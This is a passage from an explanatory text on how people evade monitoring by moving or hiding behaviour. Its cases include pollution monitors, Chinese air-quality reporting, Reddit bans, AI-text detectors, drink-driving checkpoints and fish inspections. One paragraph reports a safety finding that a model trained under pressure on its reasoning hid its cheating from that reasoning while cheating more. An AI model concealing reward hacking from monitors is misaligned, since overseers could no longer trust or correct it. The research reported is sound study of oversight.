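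An authority that judged the programme by how much revenue firms corrected would have called it a success among those that responded. Tax collected is a better measure because it reflects both reported revenue and reported costs. Third-party records work well where they cover nearly everything on the return, but in Ecuador they covered revenue better than costs, and firms adjusted their costs, which were harder to verify. Carrillo and colleagues cite a similar case from the Philippines, where enforcement against one way of avoiding customs duty led importers to use another.

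### What happened when Reddit banned communities

Online, people may be able to switch easily to an unmonitored alternative. In 2015 Reddit closed several of its user-run forums, called subreddits, for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) used over 100 million posts and comments to check whether the hate speech had moved elsewhere on the site. Users from the banned subreddits moved to many others, but hate speech there didn't change significantly. Those who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech than before.

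This is good evidence that the ban worked for Reddit but weaker evidence about the internet as a whole, since some users left for rival sites such as Voat, which Reddit's data didn't cover.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers collected posts from 120 days before each move to 120 days after it.

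| Community | Users before | Users after | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that the moves significantly reduced daily posts, active users and newcomers in both communities. The new Incels site still collected more posts in total than the old one. These findings are compatible because the researchers tested for a sudden change in daily activity at the time of the move, and activity can recover after a sharp drop. The new Incels site had an eighth as many users, who averaged about 181 posts each, compared with 20 on Reddit.

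The average rose because casual members dropped out, so it doesn't show that the move made people post more. Users who had the same name on both sites had already been unusually active on Reddit, and they posted less after moving. They make up only about a fifth of users on the new Trump site and an eighth on the Incels one, so people who changed their names could have behaved differently.

Changes in toxicity differed by community. The_Donald's users scored higher on an automated measure of toxicity and became more hostile towards frequent targets such as Democrats and leftists. They also changed how they used words like "we" and "they", in ways that suggested a stronger sense of being a group with enemies. Among Incels, most changes weren't statistically significant.

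Lower activity can offset higher toxicity, so an evaluator has to decide which harm matters. The_Donald produced about 10 per cent fewer posts after the move. If the share of toxic posts rose by more than about 11 per cent (say, from 10 per cent of posts to 11.2), there were more toxic posts in total. But fewer people were there to read them, and fewer newcomers were arriving. A count of toxic posts wouldn't show whether members became more likely to harass or attack anybody.

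The two communities also had different amounts of warning. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019, which hid it from searches and put a warning page in front of it. Its moderators spent the following months building a backup site and advertising it at the top of the forum, so members had somewhere to go when Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. Reddit banned r/Incels only two weeks after quarantining it. The_Donald's new site had nearly half as many users as its old forum, while the Incels site had about 13 per cent as many as its old forum. Two cases can't show that the warning caused this difference, but it would have made moving easier. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that platforms act before a toxic community is large enough to move as a group.

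In both communities, leaders organised the move to public websites that researchers could read. If a community scattered into private chat groups instead, it would look to researchers as though its activity had stopped.

### Age checks and virtual private networks

When a law makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, people who don't want to show identification can stop visiting those sites or switch to ones that ignore the law. They can also use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer somewhere else, so that they appear to be there.

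VPNs can distort comparisons between places with and without an age-check law. Suppose two states each make 1,000 visits a day to a large site, and one of them then requires age checks. Of its 1,000 visits, 200 continue with an age check, 300 stop, 300 go to a site that doesn't check, and 200 continue through a VPN that makes them appear to come from the other state. The large site now records 200 visits from the first state and 1,200 from the second. An evaluator who used the second state as the comparison would conclude that the law had prevented 1,000 visits, when it had prevented 300.

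Search data can help to reveal switching, but they need careful interpretation. More searches for VPNs would show interest rather than use, and someone who has installed one doesn't need to search for it again. More searches for a site that ignores the law would be better evidence of displacement if searches for sites that comply fell at the same time. Neither would show the searchers' ages. If most of them were adults who didn't want to upload a passport, children might still be seeing much less pornography, and a study of total traffic couldn't detect this.

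### Banned users who turn to other AI models

AI companies ban users they catch misusing their models, for instance to write scams or malware. A banned user can open another account on the same service or switch to another company's model. Some companies publish reports on the misuse they find, which may describe people who used several models or switched to a different one after a ban.

Such reports can show that someone switched and how they did it, but calculating how often banned users switch would also require the number who could have switched, including those who gave up. Ten described cases would be half of all banned users if the company had banned 20 people, but 0.05% if it had banned 20,000.

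The cases aren't a random sample either. A company usually sees only its own service, so it may learn about a switch because the user mentioned it, came back, or left traces that another company recognised. People who switched unnoticed are missing, which makes switching look rarer than it is. But companies also have reason to write up their most persistent and inventive users, who are probably the most likely to switch.

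A ban may still reduce harm if the user's next model is less capable or has better safeguards. To find out, companies would need to follow a complete group of banned users across services and record who turned up on each one and what they managed to do there. They would still miss anyone who downloaded a model and ran it on their own computer.

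## Hiding behaviour that continues

Unlike a banned Reddit user who moves to another website, people who hide stay in view. They do as much harm as before, but they lower the detection rate by changing whatever the system uses to notice the behaviour. That rate has three parts:

*detection rate = share that happens while the system is on × share of those it recognises × share of those that stay in the record*

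Here "in view" means at the monitored place, whether or not the system is on at the time.

People can hide behaviour that continues under monitoring in three ways. They can behave well only while the system is on. They can disguise the behaviour so that the system observes it without recognising it, as drivers do when they hold a phone low and as fish vendors in Chile did when they hid their stock from inspectors. Or somebody with access to the data can delete or change the record.

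Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a month at a place where the system is on half the time.

| Response | Happens while the system is on | Recognised | Kept in the record | Detection rate | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 100% | 40% | 400 |
| Avoid the monitored moment | 25% | 80% | 100% | 20% | 200 |
| Alter the signal | 50% | 40% | 100% | 20% | 200 |
| Corrupt the record | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 200 |

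Deleting data and waiting until the monitoring is off each halve the number of recorded incidents, although all 1,000 still happen. They need different remedies, because longer monitoring hours won't stop people deleting data, and better software won't record what people do while it is off.

### Cleaner air on one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to check whether counties meet national limits on particulate matter, the tiny particles in polluted air. Daily sampling costs about twice as much as sampling every sixth day, so the EPA lets many sites use the six-day schedule. It publishes the calendar before the year begins, so anyone can look up which days will be sampled.

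Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested whether the air was cleaner on monitored days. The monitors ran only one day in six, so Zou used a NASA satellite that measures how much sunlight airborne particles block. The data covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. It stayed level through the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth.

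Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle. Weekends, for instance, fall on monitored days as often as on any others. Zou also found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1 per cent while they were open and disappeared afterwards.

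The gap between monitored and unmonitored days disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and barely changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days without polluting more on the rest to compensate. The reduction was therefore real, but it lasted only one day in every six, so the monitor readings understated pollution over the full six days.

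A gap of 1.6 per cent is small, but it exceeded 7 per cent when a county's fine-particle pollution in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre. That was the legal limit for the long-run average. If pollution is 100 on the monitored day and 107 on the other five, the true average is 105.8. A county that kept this up and recorded an average of 14.5 would have a true average of about 15.3, which is over the limit. (This is only a rough guide, because the satellite passes once a day and measures the whole column of air, not just the air people breathe.)

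The EPA judges whole counties, so a single factory has little to gain from cutting emissions on monitored days, and factories don't usually see last month's readings. Local governments see the readings and face the penalties. They can also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Zou found that a warning was 10 per cent more likely to start on a monitored day. This suggests that some officials timed warnings to the monitoring schedule, but the increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings over ten years, which could hardly explain the whole gap.

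More frequent monitoring seems to narrow the gap. At sites that sampled every third day, it was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a response at the ones far from any daily monitor.

Officials can also avoid being measured by switching the monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) checked whether more than 1,300 US air monitors tended to shut down when local governments had issued alerts based on their own forecasts of bad air. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Missing days are easy to overlook because an average of the remaining days still looks complete.

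### Chinese pollution readings before and after automation

Until the early 2010s, local officials in China collected air-quality data and sent them to the central government without any outside check. The central government used pollution targets to decide whom to promote, so the officials had a reason to report clean air. The central government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent it the readings in real time.

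Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities that made this change on different dates. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing each station's readings just before and just after its city's date. This method relies on the air itself not changing abruptly that day. The instruments for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same.

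After automation, reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the post-automation average of 99.5. Satellite readings and the weather did not change abruptly. The new system also required more hours of data for each daily figure, but this couldn't account for the jump. The most likely explanation is that officials had been leaving out bad readings or reporting numbers lower than the true ones.

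The readings for other pollutants fit this explanation. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had much less to gain from under-reporting anything else. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent when monitoring was automated, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main results and found that they still held when the weather data were handled differently. In one part of the sample they found a jump in the satellite readings, but it was too small to matter.

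Under-reporting varied widely between cities. Of the 74 with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and in 12 the estimated jump was more than 75 micrograms. Under-reporting was more common in poorer and more polluted cities. Adding the same percentage to every city's old figures would therefore overstate past pollution in the cities that reported honestly and understate it in those that under-reported most.

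Greenstone and colleagues also used satellite and weather data to estimate what the stations should have reported before automation. The corrected average was 29 per cent higher than the reported one. Anyone who relied on the reported figures alone would have concluded that the air got much worse when the government automated the monitoring.

After automation, local governments still ran the stations, and some officials interfered with the sensors. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities then began buying other goods and services from whichever firm ran their stations. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent.

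After a city signed such an agreement, its reported pollution fell, but the satellite readings didn't. By a rough calculation, this cancelled between 65 and 130 per cent of what the reform had achieved in those cities. Cities chose when to sign, so the timing wasn't random, but cleaner air would probably have shown up in the satellite data too. Cities also took less action against firms within 15 kilometres of a station over air pollution. Officials had less reason to make anyone pollute less when good readings were assured, so corrupting the record may have increased pollution as well as hiding it.

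### How people with ankle monitors learn the unwritten rules

People under constant monitoring who can't access the record can only alter the signal, and to do that they need to know what the system reacts to. *Living Inside the Black Box* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 24 people in China who had worn electronic monitors, mostly GPS ankle devices, while serving sentences in the community. They knew the formal rules, such as where they could go and when to be home, but not how far a GPS reading could drift or how late they could be before it counted against them. One wearer was walking around outside the front door when the system recorded a departure.

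Almost all of them learned the practical rules by testing the system in small, low-risk ways and comparing experiences with other wearers. They said they did this to avoid breaking the rules by accident, not to escape supervision. Four used what they learned to live more freely within the limits. The other 20 mainly restricted themselves more than the rules required. One took a ten-minute detour to avoid a street that was permitted but close to the boundary. Another still planned trips around the old limits almost three months after the device came off.

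A second study by the same lead author, *Reading the Same Data Differently* (2026), covers 26 supervised people and 12 of the officials who review the data. Officials often overlooked brief boundary crossings and short delays, especially if they knew the signal was poor in that area. The wearers rarely saw this leniency, so many thought the system was rigid and automatic.

These interviews are better evidence of excessive caution than of how much hiding goes on. Researchers in both studies recruited participants through the corrections system, and anyone who had used the tolerances to break the rules would have had good reason not to mention it. The studies also share a setting and a lead author, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

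If alerts fall after a few months of monitoring, wearers may be breaking fewer rules, or breaking them within limits that officials tolerate. They may also have stopped going to places they are allowed to go. Anyone judging the monitoring by its alert count would see all three as success, though avoiding permitted places is a loss for people who were already complying.

### AI-text detectors and honest students

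AI-text detectors estimate from features of the wording, such as how predictable it is, whether an AI model wrote a text. A school that uses one wants to know whether students did their own work. A student who hands in an AI-written essay can reword it, which changes the features but not who did the work. An honest student's essay can also have the suspicious features, so the identity needs its second term:

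*flagged essays = AI-written essays × detection rate + honest essays × false-alarm rate*

Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the honest ones, or 160 AI-written essays and 16 honest ones. The next term, students reword half of the AI-written essays, and the detector flags only 10 per cent of the reworded ones.

| | First term | Next term |
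|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 200 | 200 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 160 | 90 |
| Honest essays flagged | 16 | 16 |
| All flagged essays | 176 | 106 |
| Honest share of flagged essays | 9% | 15% |

The number of flagged essays falls by 40 per cent but cheating does not fall, and a flagged student is now more likely to be innocent. If the school makes the detector more sensitive so that it catches the reworded essays, it will usually also flag more essays by honest students.

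Honest students therefore have a reason to adapt too. Like the ankle-monitor wearers, they may keep well away from a line they can't see. They may avoid polished phrases, or run an essay through a detector and rewrite whatever it flags. This may make their writing worse, and it stops no cheating. Their essays also become less like the human writing that developers used to test the detector, so both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can differ from the rates measured in testing. To measure either, a school would need recent essays of known origin from students who expected a detector to check them.

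An AI model can also be the monitored party. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in that reasoning, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

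### Child-abuse reports after Facebook encrypted messages

The detection rate can also fall because a company changes its own service, even if the people doing harm change nothing. In December 2023 Facebook began introducing end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The company can no longer scan encrypted messages for abuse images as they pass through its systems.

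Technology companies in the United States send reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, according to Fight the New Drug, a campaign group. Part of the fall came from NCMEC asking companies to "bundle" related reports, such as those about a single viral image.

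The NZ Herald reports that NCMEC then separated the bundles and counted 29.2 million incidents in 2024. Bundling therefore accounts for 8.7 million of the drop. The other 7 million, a fall of 19 per cent, is a real decline in what companies reported. Facebook's figures fell the most, and NCMEC told a US Senate committee that Facebook's encryption was the "likeliest factor".

This is a reasonable inference from the timing and from which company's reports fell. If companies had detected 19 per cent fewer of the incidents on their services, reports would have fallen by that much with no change in abuse. Abuse could even have risen, if encryption attracted people who wanted to hide it. The reports don't rule out a real reduction, but they provide no evidence of one. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures show only the level of reporting, not how common any crime is.

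NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives 21.3 million reports for 2025, about 4 per cent more than the bundled total for 2024. The 2023 figure of 36.2 million was counted differently, so comparing it with the 2025 figure would greatly exaggerate the fall. Neither the earlier fall nor the small rise since 2024 shows that the amount of abuse changed.

Some types of report have risen steeply. NCMEC describes a "staggering increase" in 2025 in reports of online enticement, in which someone uses the internet to draw a child into sexual exploitation. AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder to stop* (2026) describes a continuing surge in sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) despite recent changes by technology companies. Some of the increase in reports may come from victims and companies reporting a larger share of cases. Still, these increases would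 be odd if online child abuse had really fallen by a fifth.

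## How people learn a monitoring pattern, and how fast

To move or hide what they do, people have to learn that the monitoring exists, where and when it operates, and what it misses, and they don't know all this at first. Learning that it exists tends to make them more careful, while learning the rest shows them how to avoid detection. A system can therefore seem most effective in the early weeks, when people have noticed it but haven't yet found the gaps.

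If hardly anyone has noticed the system, few people will have stopped, and an early evaluation will instead understate how much it deters.

### Crackdowns that wear off

Some of the earliest evidence on timing comes from police crackdowns, which are sudden increases in police presence or penalties. In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 of them. Fifteen deterred offenders at first, but only two of those had long-term effects. In most of the longer crackdowns, the effect soon began to shrink, sometimes while police numbers were still high.

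Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013), in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*, explain Sherman's terms for this, which are still in use. Initial deterrence decay happens during a crackdown, as offenders discover that they overestimated the risk when the police first arrived, and start offending again. Residual deterrence is the effect that remains after the police leave, and it also decays. Sherman found residual deterrence in five crackdowns, and in two of them it lasted longer than the crackdown had. He suggested that police keep crackdowns short and rotate them between places, so that they leave before the effect fades and some deterrence continues after they have gone.

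Sorg and colleagues tested these ideas on the Philadelphia foot patrols, which had reduced violent crime. Officers patrolled some areas for 22 weeks and others for 12, depending on when they graduated from the police academy. The reduction in crime decayed during the 22-week patrols but not during the 12-week ones. This fits Sherman's account, although the two sets of patrols started at different times of year. Neither set showed residual deterrence. The crime the patrols pushed into nearby streets also faded within three months, perhaps because offenders went back to their old places.

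Sherman also co-wrote *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence* with Barnes, Williams and colleagues. It reports a later experiment that switched 15 hot spots in and out of targeted patrol at random every day for 248 days. The best length of absence of targeted patrol was four full days. An effect that lasts a few days could easily go unnoticed in three months of data, so this finding needn't conflict with the Philadelphia result.

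### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

Drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan had almost no experience of drink-driving checks before 2010. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised crackdown there. After a pilot in 2010, the main phase in 2011 covered 183 police stations, including a comparison group of 60 that held no crackdown. Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers told some stations to hold every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, on a regular day, and others to rotate between all three on random days. They also randomised the number of checkpoint evenings per week (one, two or three) and the length of the crackdown (two to three months).

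Across all the stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent over the crackdown and the 90 days after it. The paper's abstract attributes these figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but they are averages across fixed and rotating checkpoints, as J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* confirms. Stations with rotating checkpoints did better than the average.

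| | Fixed | Rotating |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at night | No significant change | −35% |
| Deaths at night | No significant change | −36% (*p* < 0.08) |
| Change in drunk drivers caught per night, for each extra week of checks | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Drunk drivers caught at a final check, relative to comparison stations | −32% (not significant) | −63% |

J-PAL, citing an earlier draft, gives 29 and 30 per cent for the first two rotating figures. There is strong evidence that rotating stations reduce accidents more than fixed ones do, but the evidence that they reduce deaths more is weak. Deaths fell by an estimated three-fifths or so as much at fixed stations as at rotating ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

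The third row of the table shows how the police's own records could mislead. Ten weeks of fixed checks reduced the number of drunk drivers caught by about one a night, a large drop given the trial-wide average of 1.3, while the number caught at rotating checkpoints held steady. An official who used these numbers to measure drink-driving would have concluded that the fixed checkpoints were working and the rotating ones weren't. At fixed stations, each extra checkpoint per week also lowered the number caught by about half a driver a night, with no such fall at rotating ones.

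Daytime accidents rose at the rotating stations, though not significantly. If the rise was real, it offset nearly half of the night-time fall, perhaps because people drank or travelled earlier. Traffic past the checkpoints fell by far more than 2 or 3 per cent, the share of drivers who were probably drunk. Some of the others may have been avoiding the police because they had no licence, or avoiding the delay.

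As a final check, every station, including the comparison ones, was supposed to hold one checkpoint at its second-best place in the week after the crackdown ended. About 60 per cent did. The fixed stations had never held a checkpoint at that place, so drivers avoiding the best place might have moved there. But the police caught fewer drunk drivers there than at the comparison stations. That looks like diffusion of benefits, although accidents in these areas hadn't clearly fallen.

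### What drivers learned from each trip

Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a multi-armed bandit model, named after a gambler who can learn the odds of different slot machines only by playing them. Each night, a driver who drinks chooses one of three roads or stays at home. A driver who goes out gets some value from the trip and also learns whether the police are on that road. Staying at home teaches the driver nothing, so someone too frightened to drive may not notice for weeks that the checks have stopped.

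After first meeting the police, drivers estimate the risk on each road in a simple way:

*estimated chance of a checkpoint = checkpoints met ÷ trips made*

Both counts include some imaginary trips, which represent what the driver believed beforehand. For the second-best road, the researchers estimate that these beliefs were equivalent to about eight trips with one checkpoint, or roughly 12 per cent. Meeting one real checkpoint there would raise the driver's estimate to two in nine, or 22 per cent. For the other two roads, the earlier beliefs had almost no weight, so a single checkpoint would raise the estimate to nearly 100 per cent, and one clear trip afterwards would halve it.

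Drivers also have to guess whether the crackdown is still going on. Earlier traffic campaigns in Rajasthan had consisted of one or two checkpoints, and drivers in the model expect this one to end within days.

A driver who meets a fixed checkpoint on the best road avoids that road and also the second, where the police seem fairly likely to be. The third road seemed safest at the start, with about a 6 per cent chance of police, so the driver eventually tries it, finds nobody there and keeps using it. If the checkpoints rotate, trying the third road may lead to an arrest.

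A move to the third road would explain why the final check found few drunk drivers on the second road even though accidents hadn't clearly fallen. An evaluator who looked for displacement only on the most obvious alternative road would have missed it. But the move is inferred from the model, because the trial reports no counts of drunk drivers from fixed stations on the third road. The model reproduces the trial's main patterns, but the researchers had no other crackdown to test it on.

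Drivers seem to have learned mostly from their own trips. If news of a checkpoint had spread quickly by word of mouth, accidents should have dropped sharply over the next few nights, and they didn't. Drivers who share enforcement locations through an app, like those interviewed in Queensland, could probably learn much faster. Forgetting took longer in Rajasthan. Accidents at the rotating stations stayed lower in the 90 days after the crackdown, and J-PAL estimates that the programme's effect took about 91 days to disappear.

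### Fish vendors who learned from their inspectors

People who can hide what they are doing may learn how to do it from the inspections themselves. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. In 2015, the national fisheries service agreed to inspect street markets on a randomised plan for the study *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022). Vendors travel between these markets in groups called circuits, and the plan assigned 83 of the study's 106 circuits to inspections. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and had to pay $200, about two weeks' earnings.

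To measure sales independently, the researchers sent mystery shoppers on about 900 visits to ask for hake, even when none was on display. Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points relative to the comparison circuits. When the researchers also counted hake that vendors hid or sold as "frozen", the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. They put it on ice because inspectors were more lenient with fish supposedly caught in August.

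Sales of hake in any form fell by 36 points in the comparison circuits over the same period, so a simple before-and-after count would have made the inspections look almost four times as effective as they were.

The researchers also randomised whether inspectors kept to a regular schedule and whether they came once a week or more often.

| Inspections | Change in stalls selling any hake | Cost per fish saved |
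|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6 points | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable | −19 points | $4.51 |
| Less frequent | −16 points | $4.13 |
| More frequent | −7 points | $17.79 |

Unpredictable inspections worked better because vendors could also learn from a regular schedule when they could sell. A vendor whose circuit was visited every Tuesday could sell hake at Friday's market. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that the same vendors sold more in markets the inspectors hadn't visited. However, the inspectors chose which markets to visit, so this comparison isn't random.

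The result for frequency is harder to understand, since more inspections should mean more risk. In the researchers' model, each visit raises the vendor's estimate of the chance of another visit, but it also teaches the vendor how inspectors search and which excuses they accept. Suppose a day's hake is worth $30 to a vendor, hiding it costs $5 and the fine is $200.

| Visits so far | Estimated chance of a visit | Chance that hiding works | Value of selling openly | Value of selling hidden fish | Choice |
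|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | $20 | $15 | Sell openly |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | −$10 | −$11 | Stop |
| 5 | 30% | 70% | −$30 | $7 | Hide |

After two visits, the vendor fears the inspectors and hasn't yet learned to hide the fish well, so he stops selling. The expected penalty for selling hidden fish is then $36 (200 × 0.2 × 0.9). After five visits, he expects inspectors more often, but he has become so much better at hiding the fish that the expected penalty falls to $18. An evaluator who arrived after the second visit would report that the inspections had completely succeeded.

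More frequent inspections make both changes happen sooner. In the researchers' simulation, they work better than less frequent ones at first, then worse, and then better again once vendors under either schedule have learned all they can. The trial lasted only a month, so it couldn't show that last stage.

The vendors' behaviour matches the model fairly well. Low and high inspection frequencies had similar effects early in the month, but the effects then diverged. By the end of September, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or freezing it, and after four visits almost all of them were. Some of the knowledge spread beyond the inspected markets. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, 4 per cent of vendors hid or froze hake, while none did in markets further away.

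Even so, the trial doesn't establish that frequent inspections are worse, because the gap of about 9 points between the two schedules could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.28). The evidence for the advantage of unpredictable inspections is much stronger (*p* = 0.036). In Rajasthan, more frequent rotating checkpoints seemed to reduce accidents further, though those estimates are noisy too. Extra monitoring is probably most likely to backfire when each encounter reveals a weakness people can exploit.

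The researchers also tested an information campaign that asked shoppers not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales of hake in any form by about 13 points, and vendors who faced only the campaign didn't hide or freeze their fish. In the choice model, the campaign lowered the value of the act (*b*) instead of raising the risk, so vendors had no inspections to evade. The government expanded the campaign the following year.

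### Nurses who stopped clocking in

Sometimes the people who run a monitoring system help others escape it. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluated a scheme to get nurses in rural Rajasthan to come to work. A local charity installed machines that stamped the date and time, and nurses had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day. The district health administration agreed to dock the pay of anyone absent for more than half of those days, and to suspend anyone who was absent that often again.

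The researchers measured attendance separately, through unannounced visits. At health centres with one nurse, where the scheme covered Mondays, attendance on that day changed as follows:

| Period | Monitored nurses present | Comparison nurses present |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

A six-month evaluation would have found that the scheme nearly doubled attendance. Within about 18 months of its start, the scheme no longer had any effect. The gap closed partly because attendance improved among the comparison nurses, but also because attendance among the monitored nurses kept falling, to about 25 per cent by July 2007.

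As nurses came to work less, the scheme's registers showed more "exempt days" for meetings or fieldwork and more days when the machine was broken, but no more absences. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until the charity replaced it, and the charity couldn't replace it if she wasn't there.

Nurses could learn to break the machines by themselves, but exempt days required the cooperation of their supervisors, who either handed out excuses or accepted invented ones. The scheme isn't a clean measure of how fast nurses learned, because the health administration had stopped enforcing its own rules, and changing the inspection schedule wouldn't have fixed that.

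Learning can also take longer than eighteen months. In Newark, signs that thefts from cars had moved away from the cameras appeared only after nine years.

### When it pays to be predictable

The trials in Rajasthan and Chile both support unpredictable monitoring, but an authority with few inspectors may do better to concentrate them and announce where they are. Suppose people break a rule in two places and will stop in either one if the chance of detection there is at least 30 per cent. The authority has enough inspectors to create a 20 per cent chance of detection in both places or a 40 per cent chance in one. It should concentrate them, because everyone in that one place will stop, whereas nobody will stop if the inspectors are spread evenly. With twice as many inspectors, the authority could create a 40 per cent chance in both places, so spreading them would be better.

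Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove a version of this for the long run, when vendors know the true risk. Lazear (2006) made a similar argument about speeding. Police should reveal their locations when they are scarce, so that drivers at least slow down there, but keep them secret when police are plentiful or fines are high. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) apply related reasoning to the timing of enforcement, and show why police may do best to alternate at random between crackdowns and light enforcement.

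The example assumes that people can't move their behaviour from one place to the other. If moving is easy, concentrated monitoring may only relocate the behaviour, as the fixed checkpoints probably did. Spreading monitoring out also works better when people fear detection so much that a small chance of it deters them, and drivers in the Rajasthan model dread meeting the police.

What people already know matters too. Banerjee and colleagues used their model to find the best way to hold 20 checkpoints in 120 days.

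| What drivers believe at the start | Start announced? | Best length | Share of checks on the best road | Fall in drink-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they believed in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| What they believed in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| The truth about police strategy | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| The truth about police strategy | Yes | More than 22 days | 5–95% | 100% |

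A crackdown has to be long and cover every road to convince drivers who have never seen a serious one. Drivers who know from experience how crackdowns work only need to find out that one has started, and the quickest way to tell them is to put most of the checkpoints on the busiest road. The police still need a few checkpoints on other roads, or experienced drivers would know they wouldn't be checked there.

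These percentages come from simulations that assume the police hold every checkpoint. Surveyors who visited scheduled checkpoints during the trial found that the police held only 63 per cent of them. Allowing for missed checkpoints cuts the simulated fall for inexperienced drivers to about 25 per cent.

The announcement in these simulations says only that a campaign has started, not where each checkpoint will be, so drivers can't tell from it which roads have no checkpoints. An authority could announce campaigns that it never carries out, but drivers would eventually learn that too.

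## Stopping, and how far the reduction spreads

In the choice model, people stop only when stopping is better for them than every way of continuing, so one easy workaround or one good way to hide what they do can keep them going. But the alternatives are often worse than they look. When Germany's helmet law deterred thieves from stealing motorcycles, few of them stole cars or bicycles instead. Clarke and Weisburd suggest in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994) that neither offered the thrill of a motorcycle, that cars were generally more secure, and that bicycles were of limited use as transport.

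People are also more likely to stop if the monitoring lasts. Offenders can easily wait out a short crackdown. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that if police keep a crackdown going, offenders are left with less attractive places and unfamiliar methods, and some may offend less.

Other acts end because they depended on a particular place or moment. As the red-light trade in Finsbury Park declined, burglary and car theft there fell, probably because the people committing them no longer had a reason to visit. They may still have burgled homes elsewhere. A wave of cheque fraud in Toronto and Quebec subsided around 1981, when banks got better at spotting stolen cheques. Most of the fraudsters had already been committing credit-card fraud and could have gone back to it.

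### Deterrence and removal

Offenders may also stop because they are in prison. This differs from deterrence, which affects people who could offend but choose not to. Suppose thefts on a high street fall from 100 a month to 70 after the police start using facial recognition. Thieves may have decided that 30 thefts a month were no longer worth the risk, or the courts may have jailed ten thieves who each stole three times a month.

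| Cause of the fall | If the cameras stay | If the cameras go |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | About 70 | Back towards 100 as thieves notice |
| Removal | 70 until the thieves get out, then up to 100 | The same |

An evaluator who mistakes removal for deterrence will expect thefts to stay low for as long as the cameras run. One who mistakes deterrence for removal may advise taking the cameras down, and thefts will come back. (Removal can also fail sooner than the table suggests, if a new dealer takes over a jailed dealer's corner.)

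The Croydon figures don't show whether the reported fall in crime came from deterrence or from jailing offenders, because the arrests and the fall came over the same six months. To separate the two causes, the Met could check whether crime fell before most of the arrests, since deterrence can start as soon as people hear about the cameras. It could also estimate how many offences the jailed people would have committed, which limits how much of the fall their removal can explain.

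### How a reduction spreads to unmonitored places

Diffusion of benefits was more common than displacement around police hot spots. Clarke and Weisburd identify two mechanisms behind it, deterrence and discouragement.

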